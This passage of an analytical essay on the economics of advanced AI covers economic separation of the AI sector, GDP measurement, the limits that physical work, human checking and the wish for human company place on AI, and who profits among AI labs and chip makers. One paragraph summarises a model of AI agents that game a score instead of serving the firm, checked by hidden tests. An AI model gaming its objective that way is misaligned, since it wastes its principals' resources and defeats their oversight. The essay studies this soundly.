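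The outcome also depends on who pays the AI firms. In Citrini's scenario, ordinary companies fund the AI boom by cutting payroll, so they can keep buying more AI for a while even as their sales fall. But a company with $70 million of payroll left can redirect at most $70 million more to AI. After that, its AI budget can grow only if its sales do. AI firms that depended on such customers would eventually lose sales too, while firms that already sold mostly to one another, or to a government building up its compute, could carry on.

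Separation is therefore more likely if AI firms become self-sufficient before the consumer economy weakens. A sudden wave of layoffs while AI firms still earned their money from companies that serve people would hurt the workers and also threaten the AI sector, though the same wave twenty years later might hardly affect the sector.

### What GDP would record

GDP adds up what households and governments buy, what firms invest, and exports minus imports. It leaves out what firms use up in making other products, because the price of the final product already includes it. If AI firms built data centres for one another, GDP would count the chips and buildings as investment and would rise sharply. Output that nobody owns is impossible, but Citrini's "Ghost GDP" is a fair name for output that no household ever uses.

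*AI Dark Output*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the opposite error, in which people get something useful from AI but the statistics don't count it. In its example, a company buys a $10,000 personnel service from an outside provider. If an AI provider does the work for the same price, the accounts still show $10,000. If the company does the work itself with $10 of tokens, SemiAnalysis says, GDP falls by $9,990 although the work is the same.

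That last figure is wrong for a company. Firms use up personnel services in making other things, so GDP never counted those services separately. If the company's own prices stay the same, the provider's income falls by $10,000, the company's profit rises by $9,990, and GDP doesn't change. The accounts would show the shift from wages to profits, which matters most for delamination.

The example works better for households. The price of a basic will was about $400 a generation ago and $150 more recently, and AI can write one for 50 cents. Household spending on lawyers falls, but the statistics don't count wills. Statisticians instead estimate the quantity of legal work by dividing lawyers' receipts by a price index. Once AI writes the simple wills, lawyers are left with the difficult cases and their average price rises. The accounts can then show legal work getting more expensive and declining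 in quantity, even when more people than ever have wills.

Pay statistics can mislead in the same way. When firms stop employing junior staff, average pay in the occupation rises even if nobody gets a raise. SemiAnalysis finds this pattern in the industries most exposed to AI, where relative employment is falling and relative wages are rising.

Work that nobody would have paid a person to do is even harder to count. When the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, people commission one before every project, and the accounts record only a few dollars of spending on tokens. The accounts may also put the benefit in the wrong industry. If a hospital uses AI to do its paperwork, the AI company's revenue grows while the hospital's output looks flat. Industry figures could therefore make an economy look more delaminated than it is, with growth appearing only in the AI sector.

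No one knows how much output goes uncounted. SemiAnalysis puts the pay for tasks that current AI could take over or greatly assist at about $1.5 trillion, but warns that this figure measures labour exposed to AI rather than missing output, and that most of its evidence shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. AI might also be hard to find in the statistics simply because its effects will appear later or not at all, a possibility the economist Torsten Slok raised in a February report by Fortune (2026). He notes that competition has pushed the price of language models toward zero for users, so the value has to come from what the rest of the economy does with them. Weak productivity figures don't show whether AI's output is going uncounted or was never produced.

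In July 2026 a group of economists called for urgent work to understand the economics of transformative AI. Fortune (2026) described their statement as an admission that they can't see clearly and a demand for the means to do so. Input-output tables, the natural place to look for separation, can't show whether AI-run firms trade mainly with each other. Statistical agencies already publish these tables, which show how much each industry sells to every other. But the tables sort firms by what they make, so a sale between two AI-run companies looks the same as a sale between two companies staffed by people.

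## What would keep the AI sector dependent on people?

The AI sector in the input-output example could outgrow the human economy because its need for people's work and land never grew. Economists have proposed three reasons why AI might keep needing people: someone has to do the physical work, someone has to check what AI produces and take responsibility for it, and customers may want to deal with a person.

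### Physical work and intelligence saturation

An AI system might design a heart drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it worked. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a model around such limits. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers whatever a person could do remotely, and a physical sector for everything else. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical, however much thought they take, because someone has to be there.

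If *P* is the output of the physical sector and *I* the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

*Y = [τP<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − τ)I<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>*

The weight *τ* measures the importance of the physical sector, and *ρ* measures how easily one sector's output replaces the other's. When *ρ* is negative, the two sectors complement each other and extra intelligence can raise output only up to a limit, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. Their baseline values are *τ* = 0.2 and *ρ* = −⅔. If both sectors start at 1, output is also 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 4.4 and a thousand times as much raises it to 10.5, but no amount can raise it above 11.2 while the physical sector stays at 1. Once intelligence has grown a thousandfold, doubling it adds about 2 percent to output, whereas doubling the physical sector adds 93 percent.

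Workers in the model move to whichever sector pays better. Solving its equations with the baseline values gives these results, with wages and output before automation set to 100:

| Intelligence tasks that AI does | Workers in physical jobs | Wage | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 100 | 100 | 86% |
| 30% | 60% | 134 | 392 | 29% |
| All | 100% | 107 | 578 | 16% |
| All, with unlimited AI | 100% | 743 | 1,844 | 35% |

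The early gains are large because the model starts with plenty of AI, which automation puts to use. Wages peak when AI does about 30 percent of intelligence tasks, then fall by a fifth as the remaining office workers crowd into physical jobs. After that, more AI makes each physical worker more productive, so wages rise again until intelligence saturates.

In the last row, the owners of AI receive almost nothing, because another unit of intelligence adds almost nothing to output. Workers receive 35 percent of income, and the other 65 percent goes to the owners of physical capital such as factories, vehicles and buildings. An AI company that wanted to keep its share of income would have to buy physical capital, as companies do in Carvalho's AI black hole.

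The dip in wages depends on how fast AI grows. Kording and Marinescu also simulate full automation of intelligence tasks over five years. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, or even every two years, wages never fall. But if it doubles every two years and intelligence can also easily replace physical output (*ρ* = 0.25), wages fall before automation is complete and then grow slowly without limit.

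Kording and Marinescu cite several kinds of evidence for saturation. Computing power grew enormously in the 1990s and 2000s, but information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at its peak. The productivity of medical research has fallen since at least the 1980s, even though researchers' computers kept improving. In school districts across the United States, pupils whose lessons moved online during the pandemic did worse. Workers in Denmark who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time.

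This evidence is suggestive at best. Research productivity may have fallen because the easy discoveries are gone, and more intelligence might help with the harder ones. The Danish workers were using chatbots, so their experience is weak evidence about agents that carry out whole projects. Nobody has measured *ρ* directly, so Kording and Marinescu take a value from studies of how American factories substitute machines for workers. They also chose two of the model's weights so that wages would rise and then fall. The table therefore shows a possible path for wages, not a forecast.

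The bigger question is whether people will keep doing physical work. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots can't profitably replace people because robot prices fall so slowly. An industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995, and a 2021 forecast put the 2025 price at about $20,000, which would mean the price halved roughly every 13 years. The price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. But a robot's price is a poor measure of what it can do. If better AI lets the same $20,000 arm do ten jobs instead of one, the employer pays much less for each job.

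Kording and Marinescu accept that wages would fall to zero if machines could replace all labour, though they think this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could raise their price further. In Restrepo's model, wages would instead settle at the cost of the compute that could replace each worker. Kording and Marinescu suggest relabelling the two sectors as the "human domain" and the "machine domain" if robots took over only some physical work. The equations would still work, but the model would no longer explain why any particular job belongs to people.

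Farboodi and colleagues give a reason to expect the human domain to shrink. In their model, data or capital alone can produce only limited growth, but together they can produce unlimited growth, because more machines generate more data and more data makes machines more productive. If robots learn this way, physical work would be a bottleneck only until they learned to do it. After that, the AI sector would still need steel, energy and land, but not people to handle them.

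### Cheap answers and expensive checking

The company developing the heart drug also needs to know whether the AI's analysis of the trial is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's limited capacity to check AI's work will hold back growth more than any shortage of intelligence. Compute keeps making tasks cheaper to do, but the cost of having a person check the result falls slowly, if at all. They write this cost as

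*c = wt/S*

where *w* is the expert's pay, *t* is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and *S* is her experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds. An investment in a bad start-up can look good for years, and whoever approved it is responsible for it all that time. An experienced investor spots failures sooner, which lowers the cost of checking, but her pay may rise faster than her skill.

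A firm can safely give a task to AI if the AI costs less than a worker and checking its work costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Problems arise when AI can do a task cheaply but having people check the work costs too much. Suppose AI does 1,000 units of work a year, people can check 600 of them, and a tenth of the unchecked work looks right but isn't what the customer wanted. That wastes 40 units, or 4 percent. If AI does 10,000 units and people can still check only 600, the waste is 940 units, or 9.4 percent.

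AI could also reduce the supply of people who are able to check it. Junior statisticians learn to recognise a suspicious result by doing hundreds of routine analyses, which are the first work AI takes over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their simplified model, experience settles at

*S = (T<sub>m</sub> + T<sub>sim</sub>)/d*

where *T<sub>m</sub>* is the share of time people spend on routine work, *T<sub>sim</sub>* is the share they spend practising on simulated cases, and *d* is the fraction of experience that fades or retires each year. If people spend 60 percent of their time on routine work and lose a tenth of their experience a year, experience settles at 6. If AI then takes three-quarters of the routine work, experience falls to about 3.2 after ten years and eventually to 1.5, at which point checking costs four times as much as before. To prevent this,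 people would have to spend 45 percent of their time on simulated practice, and someone would have to pay for it.

Senior experts have a different problem, the "codifier's curse". Each time an expert corrects an AI's work, she produces data that can train the AI to do the work without her. She could refuse to help, but another expert would probably accept the fee.

If nothing counters these trends, Catalini and colleagues expect a "hollow economy", in which measured output grows explosively but more and more of it is work that nobody wanted, and people gradually lose control of what AI does. The alternative is an "augmented economy", in which companies invest in tools that show what AI agents have done, young people train on simulated cases, and the law makes companies pay for the harm their AI causes. A typical firm might then consist of one person who decides what to do, many agents that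 do it, and a few experts who check the results and take responsibility for them.

In the hollow economy, AI's work needs human checking, but companies don't hire people to do it. A drug company that has to pay for all the harm caused by a faulty trial will hire a statistician to look for faults, but it may not if patients bear most of the harm themselves. Whether the need to check AI keeps people employed therefore depends heavily on liability law.

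However, firms may sometimes check AI more than is best for society. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI agents that pursue a score rather than what the firm needs, and owners who can pay for safeguards such as hidden software tests. In the model, if the amount of AI is fixed and firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in checking would make society better off. Moving money from AI capacity to checking would also benefit society, because the agents would waste less of the remaining capacity. So the case for checking instead of buying more AI is stronger than the case for simply checking more.

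### Can AI do the checking?

In mathematics, software can already do the checking. A proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid, and AI companies have used such programs on their models' proofs. Catalini and colleagues also count protein folding among the fields where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Software tests do part of the checking for programmers. In these fields, the need for checking does little to keep the AI sector dependent on people.

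People can also make results quicker to check by changing how they present them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that a scientist organises an argument once, but every reader who wants to check it has to reconstruct it. If ten extra hours of organising save 50 readers an hour each, scientists save 40 hours overall. AI could do much of this organising too.

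Even a perfect checker doesn't decide what to make. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) estimates the human effort in a project as

*H = (ν + c)E*

where *E* is the size of the project, *ν* is the share of it that involves new decisions and *c* is the share that people must review. If a 1,000-hour project is 20 percent new decisions and needs review equal to another 10 percent, people spend 300 hours on it. Automatic checking removes the 100 hours of review. It may also let the AI correct some of its own mistakes, but someone still has to say what is wanted. This protects intellectual work only as long as AI is bad at guessing what people want. A model that has seen a client's last 50 projects may need few instructions for the next.

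Where no automatic test exists, companies will be tempted to have one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose a model gets 5 percent of its answers wrong and a checker misses a tenth of those errors, so that 0.5 percent of answers contain an uncaught error. If half of the errors instead come from a blind spot that both models share, the checker misses all of that half, and the figure rises to 2.75 percent. Using a checker with different training would help, as would comparing predictions with actual outcomes, which catches mistakes that every model makes.

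Some outcomes take years to appear, such as a drug's long-term side effects or the results of a company's strategy. Human experts can't know these outcomes in advance either, so their advantage is experience. That advantage could disappear if fewer juniors gain experience while AI learns from the records of thousands of companies. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that good judgement and accountability stay scarce even when AI makes competent text nearly free. But its example, the freelance market, offers little support for this view, because the most experienced and expensive freelancers lost at least as much as everyone else. If clients had been paying mainly for judgement, experience should have offered some protection.

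Responsibility is harder to automate because an AI model has no money to pay damages. But covering damages requires money more than expertise. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to start selling insured results, and the best human checkers to gather in a few firms rich enough to cover large losses. A big AI company could become one of those firms. Its customers would have someone to sue, but the income would go to a few firms and most of the profession might not be needed. A law requiring a qualified person to sign each result would keep more people employed, but it couldn't easily ensure that they read the results before signing.

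### The wish for human company

Customers may sometimes prefer a person even when AI is cheaper and just as good. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects such preferences to create a large "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provided them. Imas includes nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters in this sector, as well as artists and craftsmen.

Imas begins with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on manufactured goods and later on services. He cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of shifts like this one, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will again be richer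 and want different things. Suppose a household's real income rises from $50,000 to $200,000, and its spending on human services grows 1.3 percent for every 1 percent of extra income. That spending would rise from $10,000 to about $61,000, or from 20 percent of its income to 30 percent.

Rich households seem to spend this way. The top fifth of American households by income spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas argues that the desire for things other people can't have is especially hard to satisfy. In one of his experiments, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some participants, chosen at random, couldn't buy it. In another, an art print made by a human was worth 44 percent more if it was the only copy, compared with 21 percent more for a print made with AI.

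Imas's business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. That shows that customers like to see staff and comfortable chairs, but not that they would pay extra for a person to make the coffee. The art experiments are better evidence, but buying a print is unlike choosing a nurse. Imas also notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. Most of them have jobs because no machine can yet do the work, so the figure doesn't show how many would keep those jobs once a machine could.

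Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human services could, in principle, keep most income with workers. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

*u = 10(1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>)*

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods she has and *L* the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can give her up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. But she gets tired of them as they become plentiful, whereas the number of human workers is fixed. With one unit of each, 9 percent of spending goes to human services. With five units of machine-made goods the share is 52 percent, and with ten it is 99 percent.

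He nevertheless doubts that this will happen. He observes that since the Dark Ages, the rich have spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have, and that we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet the share of income we spend on performers is close to zero, because we have invented so many other things to buy. He therefore thinks Imas's comparison of rich and poor households is misleading, because it shows how spending changes as people get richer when the available products stay the same.

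The other limit is time, since anyone who goes to a concert gives up an evening they could have spent on something else. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, they might not go even if the ticket were free, much as some passengers already prefer a self-driving taxi to one with a driver.

Imas replies that he is claiming only that human services will still be a substantial part of the economy, and he accepts that labour's share of income may well fall. He also limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on exporting ordinary goods could lose those sales before their own people were rich enough to pay for human services.

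Even in a rich country, the argument works only if most people's incomes rise. The carpenter whose rent doubled wouldn't hire a personal trainer. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026) describes the possibility that many people compete to please a small elite. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* suggests that human artists could end up like today's artisans, whose work appeals to a small group with expensive taste. People in this position would still trade with AI's owners but have little bargaining power.

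Customers who prefer human work also have to know whether they are getting it. The Irish Times describes an experiment in which people thought less of someone who had sent them an AI-written message if they were told about the AI, but suspected nothing if they weren't. AI can therefore undercut a human writer even when readers would prefer the human. Audiences can see a singer on stage, and some illustrators now film themselves at work to prove that they made their pictures.

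### Work that may be human by nature

A stronger claim is that AI will never be able to do some work. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) argues that AI learns from records, and that some skills come from experience that leaves no record. A nurse notices that a patient is frightened before he says anything, partly because she has a body and has been frightened herself. In Wong's model, some tasks need both this "first-personal" skill and ordinary knowledge, and a lot of one can't make up for having none of the other. AI has no first-personal skill, so it can't do these tasks however cheap compute becomes.

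This would protect some highly skilled work. Wong scored 746 occupations on how much they involve caring for, teaching, persuading and otherwise dealing with people. Nurses score much higher than paralegals on his index, though standard measures of exposure to AI give the two similar scores. His model predicts that pay for ordinary cognitive skill will dip as AI takes over routine work and then recover, because work with people still requires that skill. For example, a doctor who is good at breaking bad news also has to understand the disease.

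But Wong's conclusion that this work will stay human permanently follows from his assumption that AI has no first-personal skill and can't acquire a substitute for it. AI might learn to recognise fear from a million recordings of frightened patients' faces without ever having felt it. In one of his own examples, IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers after a chatbot began answering 47 percent of customers' questions. The designers earned the company about €1.3 billion, but a designer who works by video call from photographs of a room relies on information that AI can also use.

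Some work is human by definition, like the sport and live music that Restrepo considers, but it makes up very little of what people are now paid to do.

### Who would still do the intellectual work?

Of the three ties, only the need for people to check and direct AI's work would keep much intellectual work with people. That need is weakest where results can be tested quickly and reliably, as in mathematics and software. It would leave experts in charge of decisions whose results take years to appear, as long as the law holds someone liable for mistakes and companies keep training junior staff. Those experts would be far fewer than the people who do intellectual work today.

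The need for physical work would mostly protect jobs outside intellectual work, such as nursing, building and repairs. It would also protect intellectual work that has to be done in person, such as surgery, but only until robots could do it. The wish for human company would protect some teachers, therapists and writers, but many more waiters and carers. An economy could therefore depend on people for a long time and still fit the weak form of delamination, with AI doing most of the research, design and finance, and its owners paying everyone else for care, repairs and company.

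The wish for human company also offers little protection against full separation, because only human customers have it. An AI-run chipmaker that buys power from an AI-run utility has no reason to care whether a person was involved.

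## Who has captured the returns to AI so far?

The weak form of delamination requires the owners of AI to receive most of what it earns. In late 2026, the companies that make AI chips, above all Nvidia, were making the largest profits. Anthropic was close to breaking even, and OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in. More than a billion people were using AI, many of them for free.

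### Revenue, profit, market value and users' benefit

Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $100 for work that would otherwise have cost it $500. The AI company's revenue is $100. If compute and staff time for the work cost $90, its profit is $10. The law firm saves $400, though competition may force it to pass some of that on to clients. The AI company's market value, the total price of its shares, depends on the profits investors expect for decades to come. If the AI company cuts its price to $50, it loses $40 on the job and the law firm saves $450. The AI company's shares may still rise if investors think the price cut will ruin a rival.

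Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 47 percent more than in the second quarter and roughly 12 times as much as a year earlier. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives two causes from the company's filing. Anthropic rented compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and it took $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its profit margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent.

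The same accounts show a far larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares. Mowshowitz explains that as the company became more valuable, it had to record the notes as a bigger debt. Most of the loss therefore reflects a gain for the noteholders.

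| Latest quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 30 September | $17.0bn | Operating loss of $0.6bn |
| OpenAI, to 30 September | $10.0bn | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn |
| Nvidia, to 25 October | $115.8bn | Net profit of $65.3bn |

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 percent in a quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. The $1.09 excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Part of Anthropic's lead in revenue comes from accounting. Anthropic counts the full value of its models' sales through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its equivalent sales.

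Nvidia, by contrast, made large profits. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's products cost it about a quarter of what customers paid for them. Nvidia's net profit for the quarter was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Following one dollar

Suppose the law firm pays $1 for a program that drafts contracts, and the program's maker spends half of that on Anthropic's models. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. At that rate, 24 of Anthropic's 50 cents go to a cloud provider. If the cloud provider makes a profit of 6 cents and spends 2 cents on electricity, it has 16 cents left for the data centre itself. Tully writes that chips and other equipment account for around 80 percent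 of a data centre's cost, or about 13 of those 16 cents. Nvidia keeps 56 percent of its revenue as net profit, so if all 13 cents went to Nvidia, it would earn about 7 cents.

| Company | Receives | Profit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | $1.00 | Varies | Assumed to spend half on the model |
| Laboratory | 50¢ | 4¢ | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
| Cloud provider | 24¢ | 6¢ | Assumed margin of 25 percent |
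| Chip maker | 13¢ | 7¢ | Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 |
| Power supplier | 2¢ | Less than 1¢ | Assumed |

The chip maker receives about a quarter as much as the laboratory but makes more profit. Based on the third quarter's results, the laboratory would have lost nearly 2 cents. The split is rough, partly because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, which then keep much of what Nvidia would have earned. Most of the 24 cents also pays for research on future models rather than for drafting the contract.

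The chip makers' profits are much larger than this chain of payments can explain. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter, four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of that money can't have come from the two laboratories' customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report in *Three theses on AI value capture* that analysts expected the four largest cloud companies to invest $665 billion in 2026. Much of this money comes from investors and the cloud companies' older businesses, in the expectation that future AI sales will repay it, so Nvidia's profits depend partly on that expectation.

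Anthropic has promised much of its future revenue to suppliers too. Its spending commitments come to $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of them by value.

### Share prices in autumn 2026

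Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million at $83 each for about $81 billion. The price rose 17 percent that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to The Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That valuation was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Within a week the price had dropped below $83, erasing more than $250 billion, or over seven times what customers had paid the company in nine months. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price.

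By then investors had grown less confident about the whole industry. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, cited worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Nvidia's profit had roughly doubled in a year, so the fall reflected doubts about future sales more than the company's reported results.

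Share prices show who investors think will profit from AI, and investors changed their minds several times in one autumn. Shareholders who sold at the right moment made money, but that money came from the buyers of their shares, not from money AI had already generated.

### Cheap models and expensive ones

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Its revenue is less than $3 a month per user, and businesses pay more than half of that, so the average consumer pays less than $1.50 a month. Anyone who would have paid more keeps the difference, which appears in neither the company's accounts nor GDP.

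Prices are also falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a job that costs $100 with today's best model will cost about $43 in four months and less than $8 in a year.

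The newest models, however, have not become cheaper. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026 and $40 for its newest public model in late November. A customer who needs only last year's abilities can buy them for almost nothing, but one who has to match a rival using the latest model must keep paying full price. How widely the gains spread depends on how much valuable work needs the latest model. Finding a drug target before anyone else might require it, though drafting an ordinary contract probably doesn't.

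Open-weight models push prices down further, because any company with suitable chips can run them and sell access. Garicano and Saa-Requejo found that the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, less than a twentieth of what Claude Opus 4.6 cost. Epoch AI estimates that such models are about four months behind, which suggests that a laboratory can charge a high price for a new ability only briefly. But a reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who had helped write a proposal for a European AI laboratory, doubted that the gap was staying small. The reader cited a US government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and suspected that Chinese developers had exaggerated their models' test scores.

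Customers have moved to open-weight models less than the prices would suggest. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared the usage, prices and standard test scores of models on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models. Closed models, whose owners don't release the trained parameters, processed about 80 percent of the tokens and received about 96 percent of the revenue. Their revenue share was higher because they cost about six times as much per token.

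Nagle and Yue also found that many customers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and did better on the tests. They estimated that switching would have saved buyers about $25 billion in 2025. The tests may miss qualities that customers care about, such as reliability over a long project. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so other customers may rely on closed models even more. But these records leave out companies that run open models on their own computers. The 96 percent is good evidence that a few companies receive most of what people pay for models, but those companies were competing with one another and, in most cases, losing money.

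### Who will profit in the long run?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the laboratories to keep little of the value they create. Like Abramovitch, they argue that customers switch models easily and that laboratories that cut research fall behind. They add that the laboratories' suppliers have few or no rivals, and that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They compare the laboratories to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead.

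Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, base a similar argument on a standard result in economics, the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two companies have equally good models that cost $5 per million tokens to run. If one charges $10, the other can charge $9 and take all its customers. The first then charges $8, and the price keeps falling until neither makes a profit. Real companies usually avoid this because their products differ, customers find it hard to switch or capacity is short. Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies are less protected than most, since at least three laboratories sell similar models and hundreds of public tests let buyers compare them.

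They also cite the industries that built earlier infrastructure. Telecom companies increased the capacity of their fibre networks 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s. Prices collapsed, and the companies' shares lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of revenue as profit, although whole economies depend on them. In most of these cases, the gains went to the businesses that used the infrastructure.

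One of their calculations makes the laboratories' position look worse than it is. They assume that the industry invests $4 to $8 trillion, has to earn it back in five years, and keeps 5 percent of its revenue as net profit. It would then need $16 to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP. But companies calculate net profit after deducting a share of their data centres' cost, so a company with any net profit is already earning its investment back. If that deduction took half of revenue, the industry would need $1.6 to $3.2 trillion a year, which is still 15 to 30 times what Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning in the third quarter of 2026.

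Narayanan and Kapur disagree with Garicano and Saa-Requejo about what the laboratories will do next. They expect the laboratories to sell products that customers find hard to leave. An AI agent that works with every team in a company gradually learns how the company operates, including things that nobody has written down. Even an equally intelligent rival agent would have to learn all of this from the beginning. Employees also get used to one product and may forget how to work without it. When customers can't easily judge the quality of the work, as with strategic advice, they tend to stay with a supplier they trust. Once customers are locked in, a laboratory could charge for results instead of tokens, for example by taking a percentage of the money it saves them.

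This plan faces several obstacles. Before signing a contract, large companies can insist on the right to move their data. Much of the data that would tie them to an AI supplier is already in other firms' software, such as Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Google can add AI to products that their customers already pay for, which a laboratory without such products can't match. Charging for results is difficult because both sides can manipulate the measure. If the fee is for each complaint resolved, the customer can put several problems into one complaint, and the supplier can close complaints without solving them. Yet the customers Nagle and Yue studied paid for closed models even where switching took little effort, so laboratories may not need strong technical barriers to keep customers.

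The profits could also stay with whoever owns something scarce. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its most advanced chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite SemiAnalysis figures showing that AI chips used 9 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre production in 2025, with forecasts of 60 percent for 2026 and 90 percent for 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have reserved capacity years ahead, which new entrants can't do quickly. Nvidia and TSMC could charge more than they do, but Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies ration their products instead to build a larger market for later.

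Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, likewise expect new models to become commodities within months. They argue that lasting wealth will go to the owners of "Commanding Heights", positions that AI has to pass through before anyone can use it. They cite the railways, where men who had never built a locomotive made the great fortunes. They say such a position grows stronger as people use more AI, whereas a shortage of chips is temporary and ends when someone builds enough factories.

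In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that concentration might last in the laboratories too, because developers improve models mainly by using more compute and data. Each advance therefore raises the cost of entering the race and rewards whoever is already ahead. Moggi also warns that an AI company's high revenue per employee may only show that it can charge a lot, not that it is highly productive. His argument explains why so few companies lead, but it doesn't show that they will make money, since airlines also have high entry costs and often earn low profits.

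Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect that a large share of the gains will eventually go to firms that learn to use AI well. A tax authority could already use a model to search its files for fraud, but it must legally justify every decision and defend it on appeal, and a better model helps little with that. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling them in. If reorganising work is the hard part, the gains will spread across many firms, including ones that have never trained a model.

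Anthropic's third quarter fits the argument about scarce inputs best. Lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, but usage grew enough that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Its adjusted margin shrank mainly because compute was expensive, so suppliers put more pressure on its margin than customers did. But this was one quarter during a shortage that Narayanan and Kapur expect to end. American railways earned about 15 percent a year on their capital until 1860, and many went bankrupt after capacity caught up with demand.

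If chip makers keep the profits, income will be concentrated, but chip makers will want to sell to as many AI companies as possible, which helps keep models widely available. Lock-in comes closer to the weak form of the delamination hypothesis, because the company whose AI did the intellectual work could also use the hold-up Carvalho describes and raise its price once customers couldn't go back.

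### When a country imports its AI

A country that buys AI from abroad faces the same problem on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), a paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models a country with two sectors. In one, such as business services, many firms sell slightly different products and can adopt AI. The other, such as care, doesn't use it. Firms that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers, who have to move to the second sector. As more of them arrive, each one adds less, so their wages fall.

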